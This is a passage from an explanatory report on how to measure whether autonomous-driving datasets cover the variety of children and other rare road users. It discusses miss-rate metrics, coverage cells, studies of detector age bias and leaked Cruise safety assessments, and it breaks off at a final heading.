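# Measuring whether driving datasets cover the variety of rare road users such as children

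## What would it mean for a dataset to cover children?

An automated vehicle detects people using a model trained on camera images or laser scans in which annotators have marked the people. Engineers then test the model on other recordings. What the model can recognise therefore depends heavily on which children were in the recordings. The same is true for wheelchair users and anyone else whom recording cars seldom meet. Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) interviewed practitioners in the Swedish car industry for *Automotive Perception Software Development*. One who worked on data annotation asked how you would divide up the space to measure whether you have covered "not only enough children, but also enough variety of children".

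Children are easy to count once someone has labelled them, but their variety is harder to measure, partly because several familiar properties of a dataset can be mistaken for variety.

### How a detector learns, and how engineers score it

A vehicle's perception system turns camera, lidar (laser) and radar data into a list of the objects around the vehicle. The system may miss a road user, mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist or get someone's speed wrong, as Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) describe in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*. The detector is the trained model within this system that draws a box around each object in an image, names its class and attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1.

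A pedestrian detector learns from boxes that people have drawn. For CityPersons, a dataset of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries, annotators drew a line from the top of each pedestrian's head to the point between the feet, and software built a box of fixed proportions around the line. They also gave each person a class label from a fixed list: pedestrian, rider, sitting person or other person (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, *CityPersons*, 2017). A walking child is therefore labelled as a pedestrian. The nuImages dataset, from Boston and Singapore, has more detailed labels. According to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), it has up to 23 object classes and marks adults, children, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices. If a dataset has no label for children, someone must add one before anyone can count them.

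During training, an algorithm adjusts the detector's internal numbers until its boxes agree with the annotators' boxes. Engineers then run the trained detector on images they kept out of training and compare the boxes again. They usually judge whether a predicted box has found a person by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The person counts as found if this ratio is above one half.

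If an annotated child is 100 pixels tall and 40 wide, a predicted box of the same size that sits 10 pixels to one side shares 3,000 pixels with the annotation, out of 5,000 covered by the two together. The ratio is 0.6, and the child counts as found. If the child is further away and only 50 pixels by 20, the same 10-pixel offset gives 500 out of 1,500, or one third, so the child counts as missed and the box as a false alarm.

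Only one box may claim each person. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) follows a common procedure: start with the most confident detection, pair it with the person it overlaps most, treat any further boxes on that person as false alarms, and go on down the list. Every annotated person without a partner at the end is a miss. The miss rate is then

miss rate = people missed / (people found + people missed).

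If a test set contains 200 labeled children and the detector finds 150, its miss rate for children is 25%. The same calculation works for any labeled subgroup. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used it to show that eight detectors all missed children more often than adults.

A detector that reports its less confident guesses will miss fewer people but raise more false alarms, so researchers often quote a log-average miss rate. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) defines this as the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine false-alarm levels between one per hundred images and one per image. Miss rates also depend on which people are counted. The standard CityPersons score leaves out anyone who is under 50 pixels tall, more than 35% hidden, or sitting, so a detector could miss every child sitting on a kerb without any change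 in its score.

### Dividing the space

Coverage only makes sense relative to what a dataset ought to contain. For an automated vehicle, that is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the driving function is meant to work, including the roads, speeds, weather and road users. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset encompasses the possible conditions, behaviours and hazards of the ODD.

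To measure coverage, engineers choose attributes, such as posture or light, and divide each into a short list of values. A cell is one combination of values across all the attributes. For example, describing children by posture (upright, crouching, sitting, lying, in a wheelchair), light (day or night) and visibility (fully visible or partly hidden) gives 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 cells. A slice, such as "children at night", fixes some attributes and leaves the others open. Coverage is the share of cells with at least a stated minimum number of examples, and a cell with fewer is a coverage gap.

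Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) define coverage formally for tables of data in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*. They call any full or partial combination of values a pattern, and a pattern is covered if the number of records matching it reaches a threshold. They mention about 30 as a rule of thumb. If a pattern is uncovered, every more specific pattern within it is uncovered too. But a pattern with many records can still have no records for most of the specific combinations within it.

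Before any counting starts, people have to rule out the combinations that cannot occur and decide where "partly hidden" begins. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety guidelines ask for a well-defined coverage of the operating conditions but leave such boundaries to domain-specific standards or, failing those, to experts. The list of cells may also be incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two metrics from de Gelder and colleagues. The first measures how much of the ODD the recordings cover, and the second measures how much of the recordings the catalogue of categories covers. If nobody had made a category for stilts, a child on stilts in the recordings would lower only the second.

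### A thousand frames of three children

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 video frames. In each frame, one of the same three children, aged three, seven and twelve, walks or stands near the road, and one adult is also in view. The children change their coats, and the car films them in sun and rain on twenty streets. It films 900 frames by day and 100 at night. Something partly hides the child in 30% of the frames, both by day and at night. Nobody crouches, sits, lies down or uses a wheelchair.

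With a minimum of 30 frames per cell, the dataset fills four of the twenty cells, so its coverage is 20%. The slice "children at night" has 100 frames, but eight of its ten cells are empty. If the minimum were ten different children per cell, coverage would be zero.

A thousand annotated children in a video dataset can be far fewer than a thousand different children, because the same child may appear in many frames. *Imagine the Unseen* (2024) takes ten frames a second from the Caltech pedestrian dataset, which was filmed from a car in Los Angeles, and gets 42,782 training images. Zhang and colleagues counted only 1,273 different people in the dataset's training part. CityPersons has 2,975 training images and 19,654 people. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same type of detector on each dataset and tested it on six test sets, the log-average miss rate averaged 30% after training on Caltech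 and 21% after CityPersons. The number of people can't be given sole credit for this difference, since CityPersons also has more cities, denser crowds and more partly hidden people. A third dataset, KITTI, had 6,336 different people, five times as many as Caltech, but did worse than either, at 38%.

The dataset is also perfectly balanced, with 1,000 boxes around children and 1,000 around adults. Balance compares the sizes of groups, whereas coverage depends on whether each group is large enough on its own. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with 1,000 records of men and women. If the smaller group must be at least 80% the size of the larger, the dataset needs at least 445 women. If each group needs only 100 records, 100 women are enough. Balance is therefore the stricter requirement for named groups, but it doesn't require any variety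 within them. It is also hard to extend to several attributes at once, because the combinations soon have too few examples.

Representativeness is about likeness to real traffic. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, contrast two things that people mean by a representative sample. One is a miniature, with every group in its true proportion, like a model train set. The other is Noah's Ark, with some of every kind regardless of proportion. Coverage is the ark. Representativeness, in the sense that matters for telling the two apart, is the miniature, and a good miniature contains very few of the rare. (It cannot be balanced either, if children are much rarer than adults on the street. The claim that follows concerns only the mix of children among themselves.)

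A measure of representativeness may change little when a rare group is missing from the data, and the size of the change is easy to compute. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) study aircraft, for which the European regulator requires data to be both complete (spanning the combinations of attribute values) and representative (following the expected distribution). To test representativeness, they compare each attribute with its target distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up P × log(P/Q) over all values, where P is a value's expected share and Q is its share in the data. Zero means a perfect match, and they propose treating anything below 0.05 as excellent. They give a value that is absent from the data a nominal share of one in a million to keep the sum finite.

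Suppose that in real traffic 99.5% of children are upright, 0.2% crouch, and 0.1% each sit, lie or use a wheelchair. The frames of our three children match the light and visibility of that traffic exactly, and they score about 0.03 on posture, using natural logarithms. That score counts as "excellent", although the dataset lacks four of the five postures. A random sample would hardly do better. On average, 1,000 sightings of children would include one wheelchair user, and more than a third of such samples would include none. Stefani and colleagues do not rely on this test alone; they check the combinations in a separate step afterwards.

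The remaining property, diversity, is the closest to what the interviewee had in mind. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which the samples in a dataset differ in their features. The thousand frames could score well because the coats, streets and weather vary. But diversity is measured by comparing the images only with one another, not with an ODD, so it can't reveal that none of them shows a crouching child.

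Terms such as coverage, balance and diversity do not have fixed meanings across fields. The international standard on data quality for machine learning, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), treats completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness as separate characteristics and has no heading for coverage. In medicine, *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) uses "coverage" for the extent to which relevant subsets of a dataset are varied and balanced. The standard's measures also differ in whether they need expert input. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) lists the balance measures, such as those for image brightness and bounding boxes, as not needing it and the representativeness ratio as needing it. This may be one reason balance is easier to report.

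### What training needs and what testing needs

A gap in the training data is not always harmful, because a model can sometimes fill it in from nearby examples. Shahbazi and colleagues recount an experiment in which models had to classify points as inside or outside the outline of a cat, after the experimenters had deleted all the training points from one small patch. When the patch contained an ear, the models connected the outline on either side and left the ear out. They misclassified 54% of the cat points in the patch as background, compared with less than 5% overall. When the patch was far from the outline, performance there differed from overall performance by only about 4%. By analogy, a detector trained on children aged three and seven may well detect a child of five. It is much less clear whether it would detect a child crouching behind a bin, and we can't determine this from the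 cell count alone.

Training needs enough examples of the cases a model cannot handle by interpolating between other examples. Their proportions need not match the street, and developers may well want a far higher share of wheelchair users than appears in traffic. Reis and colleagues point out that duplicating the examples of a rare class does not solve the problem of having too few, and can make performance worse.

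A test set is also used to estimate how often the detector will fail on children it has never seen. The detector may interpolate well to children in wheelchairs, but a test set that includes none gives no estimate of its failure rate on them. The examples also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 frames are split about equally among our three children, and the detector misses only the youngest, in every frame. The miss rate is 33%, and the textbook formula for 1,000 independent trials gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But with a different three-year-old, the miss rate might have been zero. Results for frames of the same child tend to agree, so for estimating the failure rate, the dataset is much closer to three observations than to a thousand.

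The training and test sets should also be independent of each other. If the three children appear in both, a good score may only mean that the detector has learned those three. CityPersons largely rules this out by taking its training, validation and test images from different cities. Even separate recordings can be too alike. The detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on Caltech had a log-average miss rate of 10% on Caltech's test images, which came from the same city as its training images, and 47% on CityPersons' test images.

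## Are children scarce in driving datasets, and are they missed more often?

Children are scarce in every driving dataset that researchers have relabelled by age, and most of the detectors they have tested miss children more often than adults. It is less clear whether the scarcity causes the misses, because children are also smaller than adults, and detectors miss small objects more often than large ones.

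Standard datasets usually lack age labels, according to *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which describes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians. The broadest count comes from *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, for which five annotators labelled about 90,000 people in six datasets by apparent age and means of transport. They were told to mark someone as a child only if this was clear, up to an age of about 12, and to choose "unknown" when in doubt.

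| Dataset | Filmed in | Children | Age unknown | Wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe area | 2.71% | 4.13% | 0% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler (mostly cyclists) | Beijing | 0.32% | 1.40% | 0% |
| CityPersons | mostly Germany | 2.34% | 5.85% | 0.05% |
| EuroCity Persons | 12 European countries | 1.32% | 3.20% | 0.09% |
| BDD100K | United States | 0.94% | 3.64% | 0.08% |
| nuImages | Boston and Singapore | 0.95% | 2.72% | 0.04% |

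People of unknown age outnumber children in all six datasets, so the true share of children could be a few times higher than the table shows. The annotators agreed on age about 95% of the time, but they would have agreed 91% of the time by chance because nearly everyone in the datasets is an adult. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved, with 1 being perfect. It was (94.7 − 90.9) / (100 − 90.9), or about 0.42, for age and 0.84 for means of transport.

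The count also excludes people whose boxes cover fewer than 6,000 pixels, about four fifths of those in the original annotations. A child's box is smaller than an adult's at the same distance, so this cut-off probably removes a larger share of children than of adults.

Multiplying each dataset's wheelchair percentage by the number of people the team planned to label in it gives roughly 60 boxes around wheelchair users, out of 90,000.

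Some researchers have built datasets to fill this gap. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, present more than 28,000 images of people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes. They filmed all the images in one car park in Montréal on one day, using three wheelchairs, and the people in the wheelchairs are graduate students who do not normally use one. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes two older datasets. One has over 17,000 images, all from indoor settings such as hospitals, and the other has 5,819. Wheelchairs vary a good deal in frame and propulsion, but existing datasets record only that a wheelchair is present, according to Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. Their own dataset distinguishes the types, but it has 467 images and is for testing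 only.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of children and adults. Two annotators labelled people in images from CityPersons, BDD100K and the day and night halves of EuroCity Persons, which they treated as separate datasets. They included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden, and counted 19,524 adults and 591 children (2.9% of the total). The share of children was 4.9% in CityPersons, twice the figure for that dataset in the table above, and the share in BDD100K was three times its figure in the table. The table's counts used different images and size limits, and Li and colleagues used only two age labels, child and adult, so a count of children evidently depends a lot on the counting rules.

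They then ran eight trained detectors on the images. Four were general object detectors and four were specialised for pedestrians.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | general | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.4 |
| YOLOX | general | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.36% | 44.33% | 30.0 |
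| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 13.0 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.9 |
| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 |

Of the eight detectors, Faster R-CNN missed the fewest children and PRNet the most. CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults but still missed half the children, so the gap alone is a poor basis for choosing a detector. The ratio of the two miss rates is also a poor basis. Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN had the highest ratios, missing children about five times as often as adults, because they missed so few adults.

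Li and colleagues also compared children with adults separately for each detector on each dataset. Children had the higher miss rate in all 32 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 30. The comparisons are not independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same four groups of children, so a few children in awkward positions could raise every detector's miss rate. The detectors are also old. Faster R-CNN dates from 2015, and the newest, YOLOX, dates from 2021. Their miss rates show that the problem existed, but are not estimates for cars on the road in 2026.

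Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found a similar pattern with even older methods. Brandão labelled 589 people in the test photographs of INRIA, an urban dataset not filmed from cars, and compared the published results of 33 detection methods. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often, a gap of about 7 percentage points. Only three of the nine weakest methods did. Brandão suggests that the best methods may have been fitted too closely to the mostly adult pedestrians in the datasets, which would make scarcity at least part of the cause. But only about 41 of the 589 people (7%) were children, so a few unusual photographs could account for much of the pattern.

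In the study by Li and colleagues, the eight detectors missed on average 18.8% of adults by day and 37.7% at night, and 41.3% of children by day and 63.2% at night. The gap between children and adults therefore grew from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night. Both gaps are larger than the overall gap of 20.1 points because about 26% of the adults but only 12% of the children were in night-time images, as calculated from the published rates. The harder night-time images therefore raise the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's, which narrows the overall gap.

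The same calculation gives about 71 children at night. With so few, a three-point increase in the gap amounts to about two more missed children per detector, and the gap narrowed for three of the eight detectors. The night-time miss rates themselves are more worrying than the wider gap, since PRNet missed 93% of the children at night.

The results for rain are based on even fewer children. All the children's miss rates in rain are multiples of 5%, which suggests there were about 20 children. The average age gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it. Li and colleagues report that three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a significant gap in rain, and they suggest that rain may slightly reduce the bias. But with only about 20 children, a gap of that size can easily fail to reach significance.

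### What the average hides

A developer who looked only at the overall miss rate would hardly notice any of this. The overall rate is a weighted average:

overall miss rate = adult miss rate + (share of children × gap).

With the averages from Li and colleagues, the overall miss rate is 23.75% + 0.029 × 20.14 points, or about 24.3%. The children's much higher miss rate adds only 0.6 points. If the detector missed every child, the overall rate would still be only 26%. A change that raised the children's miss rate by 30 points would even improve the overall rate slightly if it also lowered the adults' rate by one point. The effect is smaller still for wheelchair users. If they are 0.05% of the people in a test set, missing all of them instead of none raises the overall rate by 0.05 points.

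Official scoring rules can hide the gap even when a dataset has the right labels. nuScenes, the driving dataset that nuImages complements, labels children separately. But Vo, Vo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SemLT3D* that the standard nuScenes evaluation merges children, pushchairs, police officers and construction workers into a single pedestrian class.

Whether 2.9% is too low depends on the comparison. According to *Children* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, children aged 14 and under made up 18% of the US population in 2024, six times their share of the labels in the study by Li and colleagues. But they made up 2.4% of US pedestrians killed in traffic that year (172 of 7,080), slightly below their share of the labels. Neither comparison is exact. Most of the images are European, and the annotators judged age by appearance, so a tall 13-year-old probably counts as an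 adult. Children are also often in school during working hours, as Brandão notes, so recording cars may meet few of them. And deaths depend on how human drivers and parents behave, so they are not a measure of which people a detector will miss.

The share of children in a test set mainly affects the average. Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults at random, which raised the children's share to about 13%, and no detector's gap changed by as much as three points. This rules out imbalance in the test set as the cause of the gap, but not imbalance in the training data, because the detectors were not retrained.

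### Small, or unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because children are small. They plotted bounding-box sizes and found that the boxes of children, and of all the people the detectors missed, were at most 400 pixels tall and 200 wide. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't test it, because distant adults also have small boxes and the plot cannot show whether detectors miss children more often than adults who are equally tall in the image.

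If detectors miss children only because they appear small in the image, training on distant adults might help as much as training on children, and a sharper camera may be the best remedy. If detectors have trouble with children's proportions, postures or clothes, dataset builders need to record a wider variety of children.

To separate the effect of height from other causes, researchers could sort people into narrow bands of pixel height and compare children with adults inside each band. Any gap that remained could not come from height. Li and colleagues report no such breakdown, and their 50-pixel minimum removes only the very smallest people, so we can't tell from their study how many of the 20 points are due to size. Even a small gap within the bands would not be entirely reassuring, because a child who is as tall in the image as an adult is closer to the car.

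Size certainly affects detection to some extent. *AmodalBox* (2026) presents a method for drawing boxes around objects automatically and groups its nuScenes results by the number of laser points on each pedestrian. The method found 15.6% of pedestrians with one to five points, 63% of those with six to fifteen, and more than 96% of those with more than fifteen. About 79% of the pedestrians had fifteen points or fewer. A rival method, OpenBox, found 40% of the pedestrians with one to five points but did worse than *AmodalBox* on those with many points, so how much the point count matters depends on the method. These figures are for pedestrians of all ages, but a child is a smaller target than an adult at the same distance and would normally return fewer laser points.

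There is also good evidence that appearance matters apart from size. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tested eight detectors, including three versions of YOLOv12 from 2025, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. All the pedestrians were more than 60 pixels tall, and annotators marked 17 points on each body and noted which were hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people with straight legs close together 6.8 percentage points more often than people who were striding or bending a knee. They missed people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, 6.3 percentage points more often than people with their backs to the car.

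Hidden body parts made a bigger difference. The miss rate was on average 21.1 points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, 12.2 points higher for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 points higher for an eye, ear or the nose. The researchers repeated the analysis using only people more than 110 pixels tall. The gaps for posture and viewing direction all kept the same sign and changed by less than 1.5 points on average, and the results for hidden joints also held.

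None of these results are broken down by age, but they are relevant to children, who, as Brandão notes, often run, play and bend down to pick things up. A parked car that hides an adult's legs can also hide most of a small child. Posture and occlusion could therefore produce a gap between children and adults even at equal pixel height, so camera resolution may not explain the whole gap.

Detectors do not always miss rare cases more often than common ones. In the images for *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, straight arms were three times as common as bent ones, yet the detectors missed people with straight arms 4.9 percentage points more often. The detectors had trained on other datasets, however, where the proportions may be different. Training on more pedestrians also had mixed effects. After the small version of YOLOv12 was trained further on CityPersons, a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate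 by 20.9 points instead of 32.7, but its overall miss rate at the same threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

### Newer detectors and cars in service

Recent work on rare road users mostly reports average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms. On nuScenes, researchers can calculate it separately for each class. A child whom the detector finds but labels as an adult then counts as a missed child, so a low score for children does not necessarily mean that the detector failed to find them.

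*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines lidar and cameras with two existing large image models trained on very large collections of images. Its detector scores 90.7 for adults, 40.1 for pushchairs and 29.8 for children. The score for children is far below that for adults, but well above the 5.3 and 8.8 achieved by two earlier methods designed for rare classes. The system is too slow to run in a moving car, and Yang and colleagues see it as more suitable for labelling recordings afterwards.

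One of their experiments bears on unfamiliar appearance. They replaced an image model trained on over ten billion pairs of internet images and captions with one trained on nuImages. The score for the rarest group of classes fell from 27.6 to 12.2, while the score for the most common group stayed at about 80. The test objects were just as small and far away as before. The wider range of training images probably explains much of the difference, although the two image models also differ in design.

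Detectors that use only cameras do worse on rare classes. Vo and colleagues tested eight of them on nuScenes, and none scored more than 4.1 on the rarest group of classes, compared with up to 54.5 on the most common group. Their own method reached 6.0 on the rarest group, or 20.8 with a larger image network. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors to find people with mobility aids in their car-park images, and the best had a mean average precision of 49.5. This score is modest given that the training and test images show the same few wheelchairs, walkers and canes. Part of the difficulty is that the nine categories overlap. For example, one is a person pushing a wheelchair, and another is that person together with the wheelchair and its user.

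It is hard to infer from such scores how often a robotaxi would miss a child, because a robotaxi has several sensors and sees the same child in many successive frames. If a detector missed 44% of children in each frame, and the misses were independent, it would miss a given child in five successive frames only 1.6% of the time. But a detector that misses a child in one frame is more likely to miss the same child in the next, so the real figure could be anywhere between 1.6% and 44%.

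For vehicles in service, much of the public evidence comes from leaked documents and single incidents. In November 2023 The Intercept reported on internal safety assessments at Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. One assessment, quoted in Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children*, contained the warning that "Cruise AVs may not exercise additional care around children". According to Blue Mountain Eagle's *General Motors' Cruise defends itself from recent allegations*, the documents also indicated that Cruise had too little data on situations involving children. After one set of simulations, the assessors could not "rule out that a fully autonomous vehicle might have struck the child".

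Cruise spokesperson Erik Moser said the report was "misrepresenting" the company's practices, and Cruise denied that its cars had failed to detect children or to take appropriate care around them. NHTSA had already opened an investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. It closed the investigation after Cruise filed a safety recall that November.

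One of the leaked test results shows why it is risky to rely on detection scores alone. The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children* reports that the car's software recognised a child-sized dummy, which would give a miss rate of zero for that dummy, but the car still hit it at 28 miles per hour.

A more recent incident involved a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco. In late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell over on a pedestrian crossing. Her father, who was walking with her, told reporters that the car stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of her and had nearly run her over. Waymo says it would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell*). The car may have braked for her father, so the fact that it stopped does not prove that it recognised a small child lying on the road.

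## Why is coverage of appearance hard to define?

The twenty cells used for the three children were only one way to divide the space. Dividing it by age, clothing or distance could have given a different score for the same frames. Coverage is easier to define for program code and driving scenarios, because engineers can list most of what there is to cover before testing.

### Code and scenarios

Software testers often report the share of a program's lines that ran at least once during their tests. Anyone can count the lines, so the total is not in dispute. Testers may prefer to count branches or paths, and de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that no single choice is best. Running every line doesn't prove that a program is correct, but any line that didn't run hasn't been tested.

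Counting the lines of code that a test runs doesn't work for a detector. A neural network puts every image through much the same arithmetic, and what it has learned is stored in its internal numbers, not in its code. *DeepXplore* (2017), which presents a method for testing neural networks, reports line coverage for 15 networks, three of them trained for driving. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran 100% of the code in each network, so a test set with no images of children could easily score 100% too.

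The same researchers proposed counting neurons, the network's internal units, and treating a neuron as covered if at least one input activates it strongly. Ten images covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in the driving networks, so the score leaves room for improvement. But improving it may not reveal more errors, because *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) cites studies that found no significant correlation between such coverage and the number of natural images a network misclassifies. A recording team also can't tell from a low score that it needs to film, for example, crouching children.

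Measuring coverage of driving scenarios, such as a car cutting in, is closer to measuring coverage of children. The main quantities in these scenarios have units and ranges. In OpenSCENARIO, a language for describing scenarios from the standards body ASAM, an engineer can split a speed range of 10 to 130 km/h into 12 buckets of 10 km/h each. According to ASAM's *Coverage*, engineers can also set a target number of samples for each bucket, exclude irrelevant values and cross quantities to get every combination of their values. The coverage grade is the share of buckets observed, so if tests have produced three of a quantity's five possible values, coverage is 60%.

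Even for a numeric value such as speed, engineers have to choose how to divide the range into buckets, and they can override the buckets that come with a scenario library. But engineers who disagree about the width of a bucket will still agree on what 42 km/h means, while they might disagree about whether a child bending down to tie a shoelace is crouching.

*Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed measuring the range of situations in which engineers have tested a robot. According to de Gelder and colleagues, Alexander and colleagues wanted a measure that gives a percentage and can reach 100% in practice. The number of kilometres driven does not qualify because it has no maximum. Coverage of children's appearance has trouble meeting either requirement, because nobody knows how many relevantly different appearances there are, and a detailed list would be too long to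 complete.

### What is a pedestrian?

*A multi-level semantic web* (Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues, 2021) calls "pedestrian" a hard-to-specify concept. People recognise pedestrians by intuition, but pedestrians differ so much that there is no agreed definition. A requirement that a car locate pedestrians to within 0.5 metres, for example, gives an exact distance but might not specify whether a child on a parent's shoulders counts as a second pedestrian.

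Dictionary definitions of "pedestrian" are little help. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's "a person going on foot", which excludes a child in a wheelchair. The paper suggests "person" instead, which includes the child, but engineers must then describe what a person looks like. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a rule based on legs, torso, arms and head only replaces one concept that nobody can specify with four others. Those body parts may also be hidden, as when a toddler in a snowsuit stands behind a parked car and only the snowsuit's hood is visible to the camera.

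Labelling guidelines settle borderline cases by convention. Under Waymo's guidelines, reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), an adult carrying a small child gets a single label, while a child in a pushchair gets a separate box. The same child is therefore counted when in a pushchair but not when carried. Some benchmarks count riders as pedestrians, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) describes a widely used rule that someone with a bicycle is a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground. By that rule, a three-year-old pushing along on a balance bike could change class several times in a few seconds.

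Finding a gap in a dataset's coverage of children requires a description of children that comes from outside the dataset. Developers can avoid writing one by letting the training data define what a child looks like, but then the dataset can't have a gap, because it covers all of itself. Hoss and colleagues report the view that a perception system can't be fully specified except by defining its training set, and that perception testing is therefore incomplete in general.

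Barzamini and colleagues tried to use text to work out what a pedestrian dataset should cover. They collected 1,207 distinct terms that occur near "pedestrian" in books or are related to it in online dictionaries and similar sources, kept the most closely related ones, and linked them into a network of things and relationships. "Wheelchair" ranked high in this network but was missing from four of the five pedestrian and person datasets they examined. They did not try to show that the network was complete, and they think that question can't be settled. A text-based method will also tend to miss what people seldom write about, which may well include children crouching behind bins.

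### No agreed axes

Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, suggest that a specification for pedestrian detection might list pose, extent, movement, activity, lighting, occlusion, clothing, the density of pedestrians and the situation. This is a sensible list, and even a partial description is better than none, but almost every entry covers several attributes. "Clothing" could mean the colour of a child's coat, its contrast with the background, or whether it hides the legs, and "pose" could mean the angle of each joint.

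These attributes are also mostly continuous. A child getting up from a crouch passes through every posture between crouching and standing, and no natural boundary separates the two. Speed is continuous too, but it is a single number on an agreed scale.

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2024) argue that adding detail to a description of the operational design domain (ODD) helps only up to a point. They note that the combinations at the pixel level are practically infinite, so a description in words can only be a coarse approximation, and finding every property that matters is practically impossible. They recommend recording in many different real conditions, so that the data also includes details that nobody thought to specify.

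A list of the children a system may encounter can be complete if the world is simulated. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) makes a safety case for an emergency braking system that works only in a simulator. Its list of pedestrians comes from the simulator's catalogue of objects, where the only children are young boys in jeans and a sweatshirt. The list covers every child in the simulator, but on a real street it would leave out all girls and any boy in other clothes, such as a raincoat.

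### Combinations and frequencies

Even if researchers agree on which attributes to measure, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) imagine a graphics program that draws a single object using 13 settings, such as camera position, lighting and texture. With 1,000 values for each setting, the program can draw 10^39 different images, while they estimate that a person sees about 10^9 images a year.

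Describing a child's coat takes far fewer than a thousand values, but only two values for each of 13 attributes still give 2^13 = 8,192 combinations. The 591 children whom Li and colleagues labelled could cover at most about 7% of these, even if one child per combination were enough.

Yuille and Liu argued that datasets may never be large enough to train or test neural networks. The claim about training looks weaker than it did in 2018, since detectors can now build on models trained on billions of internet images, but the claim about testing still holds. Yuille and Liu note that driving datasets almost never contain babies sitting in the road, so nobody can use them to measure how often a detector misses such a baby.

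Nobody knows how often children crouch, run or lie down near the roads in a given ODD, so recording teams that can't fill every cell can't simply start with the most common ones. Developers see only samples of the true distribution and can't directly check how far those samples differ from it. The distribution also changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, whose riders are missing from many datasets.

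It is hard to plan a recording around particular children. *Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) proposes a way to plan recordings for automated trucks and trams. Planners can look up road layouts on OpenStreetMap and check the weather forecast, but they can't know which people will be there. A team that parked outside a school at closing time would record more children, but most of them would be walking home with school bags, and the team would learn little about how often children play in the road elsewhere.

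The most common cells are not always the most important. Safety engineers usually define risk as exposure (how often something happens) times severity (how bad it is). A car might pass 10,000 children standing on the pavement for every child lying in the road, but failing to detect the child in the road might be 10,000 times as likely to be fatal. If the detector misses both at the same rate, the two situations carry equal risk. A dataset that matches how often each situation occurs would still contain 10,000 times as many standing children. Counting cells gives the two situations equal weight, which is correct in this example. But if missing the child in the road were only 100 times as likely to be fatal, standing children would account for 100 times as much risk, and the coverage score would not change.

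### What people notice and what detectors notice

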